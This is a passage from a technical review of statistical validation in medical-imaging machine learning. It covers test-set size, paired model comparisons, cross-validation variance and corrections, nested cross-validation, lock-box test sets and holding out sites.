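| Test cases | Hippocampus, Dice points | Tumour region, Dice points |
|---|---|---|
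| 10 | ±1.6 | ±6.6 |
| 20 | ±1.2 | ±4.9 |
| 50 | ±0.8 | ±3.2 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | ±2.2 |
| 334 | – | ±1.3 |

The tumour model must be tested on well over a hundred cases to match the precision that the hippocampus model reaches with ten. Tumours vary more in size, shape and position than healthy hippocampi do, so a test set that is large enough for one structure can be far too small for another. A confidence interval with a total width of one point requires 100–200 cases when the standard deviation is about 3, and more than 1,000 when it is about 15.

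The intervals for the smallest test sets should be a little wider than the table shows, because El Jurdi and colleagues used 1.96 as the multiplier throughout. With the t multiplier and the usual formula for the standard deviation, the intervals at ten cases would be about ±1.9 and ±8.0. They also counted each hippocampus image as a separate patient, but each person in this Decathlon task probably supplied two. If so, some of the 110 test images come in pairs, and the true interval for new people is wider.

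### Comparing two models on the same people

Most papers want to show that one model is better than another, and an interval around each model's average is a poor way to find out. If two models run on the same people, both will tend to do well on easy brains and badly on hard ones. Subtracting one score from the other within each person removes that shared difficulty. The standard deviation of the difference is

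$$s_d = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' standard deviations across people and $r$ is the correlation between their scores. If both standard deviations are 0.10 and the correlation is about 0.95, as it might be for two versions of the same network, $s_d$ is only 0.03.

If model A is truly better by 0.01 and the differences are normally distributed, the worse model gets the higher average on $n$ people with probability $\Phi(-0.01\sqrt{n}/s_d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two closely related models, two less similar ones, and two models that different teams tested on separate groups of people.

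| Test subjects per model | Same people, $s_d$ = 0.03 | Same people, $s_d$ = 0.08 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 15% | 35% | 41% |
| 30 | 3% | 25% | 35% |
| 62 | 0.4% | 16% | 29% |

With one test subject, the worse model scores higher more than a third of the time, even in the most favourable column. Thirty subjects are enough to rank two closely related models fairly reliably when both are tested on the same people, but far too few when they are tested on different people. The test subjects usually differ when a paper takes another model's score from an earlier publication.

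One model can be measurably better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap. With 62 people and a standard deviation of 0.10, the better model's 95% interval is ±0.025, so the score of a second model 0.01 behind falls well inside it. But if the difference between the two models' scores for each person has a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.01 ± 0.008, which excludes zero.

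When two models are tested on the same people, only the people on whom they disagree help show which model is more accurate. Suppose that, out of 100 people, eight are classified correctly only by model A and four only by model B, so A's accuracy is four percentage points higher. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being right in any of the 12 disagreements, and A would be right in at least eight of them 19% of the time.

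A paired test can also give a statistically significant result for a lead too small to help a patient, such as a lead of 0.001 with 10,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.03. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest borrowing superiority margins from clinical trials. A team would decide in advance how large an improvement must be to matter, and claim one only if the whole confidence interval for the lead lies above that margin.

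### How often published winners may be the worse model

Christodoulou and colleagues reconstructed the missing confidence intervals for 77 of the MICCAI papers to see whether published leads were larger than the noise. In data from the Decathlon, models with a higher mean Dice score tended to have a smaller standard deviation, so they fitted a curve that predicts the standard deviation from the mean. The winning method's interval had a median width of 0.03, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the winner's interval. This comparison shows how imprecise the scores are, but it can't show how many of the rankings are wrong because it ignores the pairing between methods tested on the same cases.

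*False Promises* takes pairing into account. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better, given the published results. For segmentation, this is

$$P = T_{n-1}\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B)}{s_d}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_A$ and $\hat\mu_B$ are the two mean Dice scores and $T_{n-1}$ is the cumulative t distribution. They estimated the standard deviations from the same curve, and set the correlation to 0.67, the median between pairs of models in the Decathlon. With 62 cases, a lead of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.10, the probability is 17%.

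Comparing two classification models requires knowing how often both were right. Papers rarely report this, so the study assumed 67% of cases, the median from its own tests on 12 tasks. Subtracting that share from each model's accuracy gives the share of cases that only that model got right. A simulation then draws many pairs of true rates compatible with those counts and records how often the second model's rate is at least as high as the first's.

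The probability exceeded 5% in 53% of the 131 segmentation papers that gave enough information, and exceeded 30% in 25% of them. Among the 43 classification papers, it exceeded 5% in 86% and exceeded 30% in 58%. Its maximum is 50%, at which the ranking is no better than a coin toss.

If the individual probabilities are right, simple bounds put the share of wrong rankings between about 9% and 23% for segmentation, and between 19% and 38% for classification, so the 86% figure does not mean that 86% of classification claims are false. These shares are still large, given that only about one paper in ten had run a significance test.

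The typical lead was 0.01 for both accuracy and Dice. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that bringing the probability of a false claim below 5% with that lead would require a classification test set at least eight times the median of 500 images, and a segmentation test set ten times the median of 62. These sizes apply when a team has already observed a lead of 0.01. A team that expects a true lead of 0.01 would need more than twice as many cases, because the observed lead will be below 0.01 about half the time.

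### Objections to the estimate

The multiple of ten for segmentation averages over very different organs. A requirement of 620 cases corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19 for each model, close to the median of 0.22 that André and colleagues found across the Decathlon tasks. Brain structures can require far fewer cases. With the standard deviations that El Jurdi and colleagues measured and the same correlation of 0.67, an observed lead of 0.01 would need about 16 people for the hippocampus and about 255 for the tumour region.

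The curve used to fill in missing standard deviations can be badly wrong for an individual paper. At a mean Dice score of 0.90 it gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.08, almost three times what El Jurdi and colleagues found for the hippocampus. When Christodoulou and colleagues checked the curve against 56 earlier competitions, the median error in interval width was 0.002, but the upper quartile was 0.042, more than the width of a typical interval. *False Promises* repeats the analysis with higher and lower standard deviations and reaches the same overall conclusion, so the problem affects conclusions about single papers more than conclusions about the field.

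A correlation of 0.67 may also be too low for many papers, because it comes from competition entries by different teams, whereas many papers compare a network with a slightly modified version of itself. Two versions of the same network tend to fail on the same people, which makes a small lead more trustworthy.

For classification, the assumption that both models are right on 67% of images is harder to defend. If two models are 90% and 89% accurate, they must both be right on at least 79% of images. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 79%. This implies that the two models never fail on the same image, which is very unlikely because some images are hard for any model. With 500 images, it gives a 31% probability of a false claim. If both models were right on 86% of the images, the probability would be about 20%, still four times the 5% threshold.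 The adjustment affects every pair whose average accuracy is above 83.5%, and it overstates the risk for them. For less accurate models, the estimate can understate the risk. At accuracies of 80% and 79%, Christodoulou and colleagues' formula requires about 6,800 images, nearly 14 times the median.

Other assumptions make the published probabilities too low. The segmentation formula uses a flat prior, which treats a true lead of 0.50 as being as likely as one of 0.01, although almost every real improvement is small. With 62 people, an observed lead of 0.01 and a standard deviation of the difference of 0.08, the flat prior gives a 16% probability that the second method is at least as good. A prior centred on no difference, with a standard deviation of 0.01, raises this to about 25%.

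The calculation also treats the top two methods as if they had been chosen before the test. It can't correct for overfitting when a team tries many versions on the same test set and publishes the best one, because papers don't report the failed versions.

Finally, the formulas compare two trained models, while most papers claim that a new method is better. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point can change its test score by more than 0.01. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the same formulas and finds that the probability of a false claim rises drastically. To measure this variation, a team has to train each method several times.

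## Cross-validation when a dataset has no split

Cross-validation is attractive for small cohorts with no predefined split because every participant serves as a test subject. If a team holds out six of 30 participants for testing, it gets six test scores from a model trained on the other 24. With five-fold cross-validation, it gets 30 test scores, and each model still trains on 24 participants. However, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies in which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation.

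### K-fold cross-validation by subject

The researchers first choose the number of folds, k, often five or ten. They then take these steps:

1. List the people in the dataset, and attach every scan, slice and trial to its person.
2. Shuffle the people and deal them into k folds of about equal size. For a diagnostic task, keep the share of patients similar in each fold.
3. Set aside all the data from one fold.
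4. Using only the other folds, do everything that learns from data: rescale the features, choose which ones to keep, choose the settings, fit the model and decide when to stop training.
5. Run the model on the people set aside, and record one score per person.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other folds.
7. Average the scores over people.

Splitting the data by participant gives each person one score, from a model that never saw that person's data. Software that shuffles individual trials or slices causes leakage, because data from the same person end up in both the training and test sets. *Offline and simulated-online fNIRS decoding of ankle movements for prospective exo-ankle control* describes a recent correction of this error. An earlier version of the analysis randomly assigned single observations to ten folds. The new version leaves out one participant at a time, and its best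 classifier scored 72.5% on a three-way task where always guessing the most common class would score 50%.

Cross-validation tends to overestimate error slightly, because each model trains on fewer people than the dataset contains. In a simulated regression by Bates and colleagues with 50 cases and 500 features, ten-fold cross-validation estimated the average error at 2.61, when it was actually 2.37. With 100 cases, the figures were 1.61 and 1.54. Using more folds reduces this bias but requires training more models.

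### Leave-one-subject-out and repeated random splits

Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation treats each person as a fold. With 30 people, every model trains on 29, and two teams with the same data always get the same folds. This requires 30 rounds of training, which is easy for a linear classifier but demanding for a segmentation network that takes a day to train. The method suits very small cohorts, where removing even two or three more subjects from training would make the model worse.

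Leave-one-out cross-validation can give badly misleading accuracy estimates in diagnosis. Suppose a dataset has 20 patients and 20 volunteers, and a classifier always predicts whichever group is larger in its training set. Leaving out a patient makes the volunteers the larger group, so the classifier wrongly predicts "volunteer". Leaving out a volunteer causes the opposite error, so the estimated accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. Leaving out one patient and one volunteer together avoids this.

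With repeated random splits, researchers draw perhaps 20% of the people as a test set, train on the rest, and repeat with a new draw. They can stop after any number of splits, but how often each person is in the test set depends on chance. After five such splits, about a third of the people will never have been in it, and after 20 splits about 1%.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved that using some people more often than others, as random splits do, makes a cross-validation score less precise. They separate the score's variance into a part due to which people are in the dataset and a part due to how the researcher divides them. For a given training-set size, the first part is the same for all the usual schemes. K-fold removes the main part of the second, which random splits do not, because it tests on each person once and trains on each person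 equally often. Under further conditions, leaving out one case at a time has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme.

That result seems to conflict with Varoquaux's simulations, in which leave-one-out gave estimates further from the true value than repeated random splits did. The proof assumes that the joint effects of several people on the score are small compared with their separate effects, and a classifier trained on 30 people may not meet this condition.

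Repetition still helps. Eve and colleagues calculated that, on real data (tissue images and text), a single 20% test set would have to be up to about 11 times larger to match the precision of 20 random splits with test sets of that size. Testing every case instead of 20% of them accounts for a factor of five. The rest probably comes from testing each case with several models, whose errors partly cancel. This measure covers only the noise from having few test cases, not differences in true performance between models trained on different data. For a small cohort, repeating k-fold with new shuffles is usually a better use of computing time than drawing random splits, because it tests every subject equally often.

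### Seven brains, one without lesions

Li, Zhygallo and Menze (2018), in *Automatic Brain Structures Segmentation Using Deep Residual Dilated U-Net*, used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation on the seven public MRBrainS18 brains, from which Yang later took single fixed test cases. In each of seven rounds, they trained on slices from six people and tested on the remaining one. They compared two systems they had entered in the competition. One used a single type of network, DRUNet, to label all the tissues at once. The other combined DRUNets with a lesion-finding network from an earlier competition.

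The table gives the boundary error in millimetres (lower is better). This error is the 95th percentile of the distance between the predicted and reference outlines, averaged over eight tissues.

| Subject | DRUNet alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 3.15 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 6.07 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 4.17 | 6.58 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 8.07 |
| Average | 4.36 | 4.89 |

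DRUNet's boundary error was worst on Subject 4. The average Dice scores on this brain were 0.73 for DRUNet and 0.77 for the combined system. Li and colleagues found that the scan showed a healthy brain with no lesions or infarcts. They suggest that DRUNet did worse because its training had included labels for infarcts and other abnormalities, while the combined system had trained only on the eight main tissues.

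The scoring may also have contributed. If a brain has no lesions, a model that labels even one voxel as lesion gets a Dice score of 0 for that tissue. A model that averages 0.85 on the other seven tissues would then average 0.74 over all eight.

Without subject 4, DRUNet's average boundary error would be 1.0 mm better than the combined system's. With subject 4, its lead is only 0.5 mm. A team that tested on subject 4 alone would have put the combined system 2.4 mm ahead, and a team that tested on subject 7 alone would have put it 5.6 mm behind. The combined system did better on four of the seven people but had the worse average, mainly because of subject 7, whom Li and colleagues don't discuss. Even the ordinary standard error of the 0.5 mm lead is about 1.0 mm, so seven people can't rank these systems. (On the organisers' 23 hidden test scans, DRUNet alone came ninth of 22 teams and the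 combined system twelfth.)

The table is useful because it shows each person's results separately. Li and colleagues also compared DRUNet with a standard U-Net in the same seven rounds, and the average Dice scores were 0.809 for DRUNet and 0.783 for the U-Net. They report only these averages, so readers can't tell whether DRUNet scored higher on most of the brains or much higher on just one or two.

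### Choosing features and settings inside the loop

Step 4 of the algorithm is the easiest to get wrong, because the team has to choose features and settings again in every round. Nested cross-validation does this with a second cross-validation inside each training set. In Baygin and colleagues' EEG example, which has 30 participants, the outer loop leaves out one participant in each round. The inner loop divides the other 29 into five folds, again by person, and finds the settings and number of features that work best. The team then refits the whole pipeline on all 29 and runs it once on the participant left out.

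If the team is choosing among ten combinations of settings, each outer round needs 50 inner trainings and a refit. The table compares the computation required for a cohort of 30.

| Scheme | Models to train | When it suits a small cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold | 5 | Slow networks with settings fixed in advance |
| Leave-one-subject-out | 30 | Very few people and a fast model |
| Five-fold, repeated ten times | 50 | Scores that change with the shuffle |
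| Nested: 30 outer rounds, five inner folds, ten combinations | 1,530 | Any study that chooses features or settings from its data |

Baygin and colleagues also describe checking for leakage by shuffling the labels between people 999 times and repeating the complete procedure each time. In this example, that would take another 1.5 million trainings, so the check is practical only for models that train quickly.

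The 30 outer rounds may choose different settings. This is acceptable because the score measures the whole learning procedure, including how it chooses settings. Eve and colleagues make the same point about early stopping and checkpoint selection, provided that both use only data from the training set.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured the effect of omitting the inner loop. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases with 50 features of random noise, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used two pipelines, one with a support vector machine and one with logistic regression, both with feature selection.

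Choosing the features and settings on the whole dataset before running ten-fold cross-validation gave accuracy considerably above 50%. The bias was largest in small samples but still present with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a single held-out test set both avoided it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes, and chance would produce about that many exceptions.

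Vabalas and colleagues then moved either feature selection or tuning inside the loop, leaving the other outside. With only tuning inside, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size. With only feature selection inside, it was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes for the support vector machine and at 2% for logistic regression. Selecting features outside the loop therefore inflated accuracy more, as it did in Rosenblatt and colleagues' connectome study. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in pipelines that rely less on feature selection.

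A smaller demonstration shows how far a flexible classifier can bend to fit noise. It used ten random points with two features each. A support vector machine that had trained on all ten classified two of them with 81% accuracy, averaged over 1,000 runs. When it trained on the other eight, it scored 50% on the same two. (This is a cruder mistake than tuning on the test data, because the test points were in the training set.)

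With features that did carry some signal, accuracy under nested cross-validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from roughly 700 cases. The faulty procedure often gave 100% with fewer than 60 cases. A small study that makes this mistake can report a higher accuracy than a large study that validates correctly. Vabalas and colleagues also surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median of 80 participants. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70. Both faulty cross-validation and selective publication would produce this pattern, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

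### Which model the score describes

Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, but the team usually releases an eleventh, trained on everyone, which nobody has tested. The cross-validation score estimates how well the learning procedure performs on average. It may provide no information about how the eleventh model differs from that average, as Bates and colleagues proved for least-squares regression.

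They also found that if the number of features stays fixed while the dataset grows, the difference between the fitted model's error and the average error soon becomes negligible. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, both the fitted model's error and the cross-validation estimate vary around the average error by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. These variations are uncorrelated in large samples, so the difference never becomes small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. Brain-imaging studies often have thousands of features and few people, so they are far from the case with a fixed number of features.

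In simulations of logistic regression, however, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the error estimated by cross-validation and the fitted model's actual error. They also found a weak correlation for models that penalise large coefficients, as most imaging classifiers do. A good cross-validation score is therefore slightly encouraging about the released model, but it is mainly evidence about the procedure that produced the model.

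### Why the scores are not independent

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their subjects. Each test subject also helps train the models tested on the other folds. One unusual subject can therefore affect everyone's score, and the ordinary standard error, which assumes independent scores, is usually too small.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, broke the variance into three parts. Let $n$ be the number of people, $m$ the number in each fold, and $\bar e$ the average of their errors. Then

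$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's error, $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors of two people in the same fold, who share a model, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between the errors of two people in different folds. The ordinary formula keeps only the $\sigma^2$ term. With 100 people in ten folds, the weights on $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$ are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. If $\gamma$ is 1% of $\sigma^2$, it nearly doubles the variance.

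It would be natural to estimate all three parts from the errors, but this is impossible without further assumptions. Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased formula could contain only products of two errors. Let $a$ be the total weight that such a formula gives to squared errors, $b$ the weight on pairs from the same fold and $c$ the weight on pairs from different folds. If the average error is $\mu$, the formula's expected value is

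$$a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2).$$

For this to equal the variance whatever the data, the weights must be $a = 1/n$, $b = (m-1)/n$ and $c = (n-m)/n$. The $\mu^2$ terms must also cancel, which requires $a+b+c=0$. But those weights add to 1, so no such formula exists.

This is because one cross-validation gives only one average, which can't show how much the average would vary between datasets. Shuffling the same people into new folds doesn't give a second, independent average. The proof also applies to leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, but it doesn't rule out formulas for estimating this variation that are slightly biased or that work only for some kinds of data.

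Confidence intervals from the ordinary formula can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated data resembling a small imaging study, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be right. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that 95% intervals from k-fold cross-validation had an average coverage of about 55% across 1,833 real datasets and three common algorithms.

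### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

The usual remedy comes from Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who studied repeated random splits. Suppose there are $J$ splits, each split's score has variance $v$, and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$. The sample variance of the scores, $S^2$, has an expected value of only $v(1-\rho)$, because the part that all the scores share doesn't show up as a difference between them. Dividing one by the other shows that $S^2$ has to be multiplied by

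$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The data don't reveal $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio substituted a guess. They assumed that the error on a case depends on the case and not on who was in the training set. Two scores are then correlated only because their test sets overlap, and $\rho$ equals the fraction of the data in each test set. With $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ test cases, the estimated variance becomes

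$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) S^2.$$

For ten folds, $n_2/n_1$ is 1/9, so the factor rises from 0.10 to 0.21 and the standard error is about 1.45 times the naive one. If the ten fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, the naive 95% interval is ±0.043 and the corrected one is ±0.062. The multiplier is 1.50 for five folds and 1.43 for leave-one-subject-out with 30 people. It is much larger for many random splits. With 100 splits that each test 10% of the people, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.12 and the multiplier is 3.5.

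The correction is only a rule of thumb for k-fold cross-validation, because k-fold test sets don't overlap. Nadeau and Bengio's assumption would make the fold scores independent, so they would need no correction. In practice the training sets matter, so some widening of the confidence interval is sensible, but the derivation doesn't show how much. Nadeau and Bengio expected their guess to work best for simple or stable models and worst for methods such as decision trees, which can change a lot when the training data change slightly.

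In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the uncorrected test found differences far more often than it should have, while the corrected test was about right or slightly cautious. The correction did less well on the real datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, where it raised average coverage from about 55% to about 76%, still well short of 95%. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores as if it were the standard error of their average has no theoretical basis, but it was safer, with coverage of about 87%.

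### An interval from nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues instead use an inner loop to measure how far cross-validation estimates stray from the true error. They also call this nested cross-validation, although the inner loop doesn't choose any settings. They divide the data into $K$ folds, set one aside, and run cross-validation on the rest to get an estimate, $\bar e_{\text{in}}$. They then train a model on all the remaining folds and calculate its average error on the fold they set aside, $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.

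The gap between the two averages includes the error of the cross-validation estimate and also the noise from having only $m$ test cases in the outer fold. The noise can be estimated from the variance of the outer errors, $s^2_{\text{out}}$, and subtracted:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSE}} = \text{average of } (\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2 \;-\; \text{average of } \frac{s^2_{\text{out}}}{m}.$$

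The averages are taken over all the folds and many random divisions of the data. The square root of this quantity, after small adjustments for the size of the training sets, replaces the standard error in the confidence interval. The table shows how often the intervals missed the fitted model's true error in simulations with 1,000 features; the intended rate was 10%.

| Simulated data | Ordinary interval | Nested interval | Width compared with ordinary |
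|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases, unrelated features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200 cases, unrelated features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 cases, correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

Bates and colleagues designed the nested interval for the fitted model's error because they could estimate the uncertainty for that quantity but not for the average error over training sets. In these simulations, the interval captured both about equally often. Holding out a single fifth of the data gave intervals about 2.2 times as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation, so the nested interval kept part of cross-validation's advantage in precision.

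Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computing time. With ten folds, each random division requires 100 model fits, and Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions, or 20,000 fits. At one hour per fit, a neural network would need more than two years on one machine. The method is practical for linear classifiers on tables of brain measurements, as long as each person's data stay in one fold and each person's errors are averaged into a single value.

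### Making two equal classifiers look different

Repeating cross-validation can also make a difference between models look more certain than it is. Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 0.01 over ten folds, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03 across folds. An ordinary paired t-test gives t = 1.05, which is far from significant. If the team repeats the cross-validation ten times with new shuffles and gets the same average and standard deviation, the 100 differences give t = 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001, even though the team hasn't scanned anyone new. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction, t is 0.73 for the ten differences and 0.96 for the hundred.

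Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) tested this on real brain data in *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*. To get two classifiers with no built-in advantage over each other, they trained a logistic regression in every round, then made one classifier by adding a random set of numbers to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same numbers. The tasks were to identify Alzheimer's disease in 444 people from ADNI, autism in 600 from ABIDE, and sex in 1,000 children from ABCD. They used between two and 50 folds, repeated the cross-validation up to ten times, and ran each combination 100 times.

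With the ordinary paired t-test on the ABCD data, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, and increasing the folds from two to 50 raised it by seven. The corrected test was more conservative, but it too was most likely to give a significant result with many folds and repetitions.

These significant results aren't all false positives in the strict sense, because for any particular set of random numbers, adding them may give a slightly better classifier than subtracting them. But the true difference doesn't depend on how many times a researcher re-splits the same children's data, so the evidence shouldn't strengthen so steeply with the number of repetitions.

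Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers, using 25 combinations of folds and repetitions and four statistical tests. On the ABCD data, each of the ten pairs of classifiers differed significantly in at least one of the 100 analyses, but no pair did in all of them. On ADNI, all five classifiers had accuracies between 78% and 80%, yet some analyses found significant differences. A team could search for a combination that favours its own model, and reviewers rarely ask why a paper used five folds or ten.

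Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend tests that depend less on the number of folds. McNemar's test counts the people whom only one of the models classifies correctly. DeLong's test compares the models' AUCs, where the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random volunteer. Researchers could still choose the test that gives the result they want, because McNemar's test found a significant difference in 44% of the analyses and DeLong's in 30%. Neither test fully solves the problem of overlapping training sets, and O'Connell and Speiser note that DeLong's formula accounts only for the uncertainty due to which people were tested. Like Christodoulou and colleagues, Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest setting a minimum worthwhile improvement beforehand, for example five percentage points. Fixing the folds, the repetitions and the test in advance would remove most of the remaining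 freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

### No more people and no new site

Cross-validation tests a model on every subject in the dataset and no one outside it. Adding random splits reduces the variance of the score, but only towards a floor that depends on the dataset. If a model succeeded on all seven MRBrainS18 brains, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would still be only 65%, assuming the seven results are independent.

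All seven scans also came from one 3-tesla Philips scanner in Utrecht, with the same settings. A model that relied on some peculiarity of those images would therefore not be penalised for it in any of the seven rounds, and no way of dividing the subjects can show how the model would perform on another scanner. If a dataset covers several sites, researchers can leave out a whole site at a time. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), which checks a method for bounding a model's error against a separate group of subjects, lists this as future work.

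## New held-out sets and other cohorts as test data

Cross-validation uses every subject for both training and testing, so it leaves no unseen subjects for testing the finished model. A team can hold some subjects out, even if the dataset has been public for years without a split. If the team chooses them at random before training anything and publishes the list, other teams can test on the same subjects.

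### Drawing and publishing the list

ClinicaDL's *Splitting data*, part of the manual for a software package that trains networks on brain scans, describes how to do this:

1. List every participant and scanning session in a table.
2. Choose the size of the test set, as a number or a share of participants.
3. Name the variables on which the training and test sets should match, such as age and sex.
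4. Set a seed, which is a number that makes the random draw repeatable.
5. Run the splitting tool. It draws participants at random, compares the two sets with statistical tests, and draws again until the balance is satisfactory.
6. Share the files that the tool saves, which list the people in each set and show how well the sets match.
7. Draw the validation set or the folds from the training list only.

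The tool keeps all of a person's sessions on the same side of the split. By default, the test set includes only each person's first session, so someone scanned six times counts no more than someone scanned once. Redrawing the split until the sets match doesn't cause leakage, because the tool compares ages and sexes and doesn't use model scores.

Balance tests have little power in small cohorts. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, a six-year difference in average age between 48 training subjects and 12 test subjects would not be significant at the 5% level. It is safer to sort people into groups, called strata, and draw the same share from each. Stratifying matters most for diagnosis. If a team draws 12 people at random from 30 patients and 30 volunteers, about one draw in ten will contain at least three times as many people from one group as from the other.

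A small cohort can be stratified on only a few variables. Two diagnoses, two sexes, three age bands and three sites make 36 strata, so a cohort of 60 would average fewer than two people in each. The team then has to choose the one or two variables most likely to affect the score.

*MedSeg-7D*, an anonymous 2026 release of seven medical datasets, uses a fixed split of the 369 labelled BraTS 2020 tumour volumes, with 295 for training and 74 for testing, and publishes the list and the seed. However, BraTS 2021 contains the same volumes under different patient identifiers. A team that trains on BraTS 2021 and tests on those 74 volumes would be testing on its training data, and comparing identifiers wouldn't reveal the overlap.

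### Opening the test set once

A published list doesn't stop a team from checking its test score after every change. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues, in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, recommend a "lock box", a test set that nobody looks at until the analysis is final.

An experiment with EEG recordings from 24 people showed the need for a lock box, which is data set aside until the classifier settings have been chosen. The labels were shuffled, so no classifier could really do better than chance. Each of 1,000 runs put 12 people in the lock box and used five-fold cross-validation on the other 12 to compare 40 classifier settings. The winning settings had an average AUC of 0.516 on the people used to choose them and 0.500 on the lock box.

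That bias is small, but it came from a single choice among 40 options. In a second experiment, an algorithm adjusted the weights of 64 frequency bands over 400 rounds, keeping changes that raised the cross-validation score. In all 16 separate runs, results on the development set were significantly above chance. Results on the lock box were significantly above chance in only one run, about as many as a 5% false-positive rate would produce.

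If the lock-box score is disappointing, the team can try a new analysis, but Powell and colleagues say it must fill the box with new data. Reshuffling data from the same people isn't enough, because the team has already learned something from them. They also recommend publishing the lock-box score alongside the development score, which will usually be higher.

If a team can fix its whole analysis in advance, Powell and colleagues prefer preregistration (publishing the plan before analysing the data) to a lock box, because all the data can then contribute to the score. Nested cross-validation also tests on all the data, but it needs an automatic rule for choosing settings. A lock box still works when researchers make some of those choices by hand.

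*Predicting recovery following stroke* divided patients into five groups with similar recovery times, initial severity, lesion sizes and language scores. It kept the fifth group as a single lock box, unused until training and tuning on the other four were finished.

In *Choosing explanation over performance*, researchers predicted intelligence from brain connections in 610 people from the Human Connectome Project and held out another 196 as a "lock box" test set. Across models of general intelligence, performance in the two groups correlated at 0.89. Models that did well in development therefore tended to do well in the lock box too, but the correlation would be just as high if every lock-box score had fallen by the same amount.

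### Dividing a cohort of sixty

Each person placed in the test set leaves one fewer for training. The table shows this trade-off for a cohort of 60. The Dice intervals assume a standard deviation of 0.10 between people, and the accuracy column gives the Wilson interval for a model that classifies 75% of its test subjects correctly.

| Test subjects | Training subjects | 95% interval, mean Dice | 95% interval, accuracy |
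|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52 | ±0.084 | 41–93% |
| 12 | 48 | ±0.064 | 47–91% |
| 20 | 40 | ±0.047 | 53–89% |
| 28 | 32 | ±0.039 | 57–87% |
| 60, in five folds | 48 per fold | ±0.026 or wider | 63–84% or wider |

In a dataset of 60 people, the common 80/20 split leaves 12 for testing. If a diagnostic model gets nine of them right, its performance can't be distinguished from a coin toss. The same accuracy on 28 people would rule out guessing, but testing on that many leaves only 32 for training.

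The effect of the smaller training set depends on the task. Training on fewer people made little difference in Flint and colleagues' depression data but a large difference in Kong and colleagues' film decoding.

With 60 people, publishing a fixed list of five folds is usually better than publishing a fixed test set. Every person then supplies a test score, and teams that use the same folds can still compare their models person by person. (The true intervals are at least as wide as those in the last row, because cross-validation scores aren't independent.) A lock box of 12 people could still reveal severe overfitting, such as 90% accuracy in development but only six of 12 correct in the lock box.

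A fixed test set makes more sense with several hundred people. Setting aside 100 of 500 people removes a fifth of the training data and gives a Dice interval of ±0.02. If the team then retrains on all 500 before releasing the model, the published score comes from the model trained on 400, which is probably slightly worse than the released one.

### Holding out a hospital

To test generalisation to a new hospital, researchers hold out everyone scanned there. In *Frequency‐ and Network‐Specific Changes in Functional Connectivity Reflect Pathophysiological Mechanisms*, researchers trained and tuned classifiers for Parkinson's disease on people from Padua, then applied them unchanged to people from Rome. This is a clean test, but it includes only one new site, so it provides limited evidence for a claim about hospitals in general.

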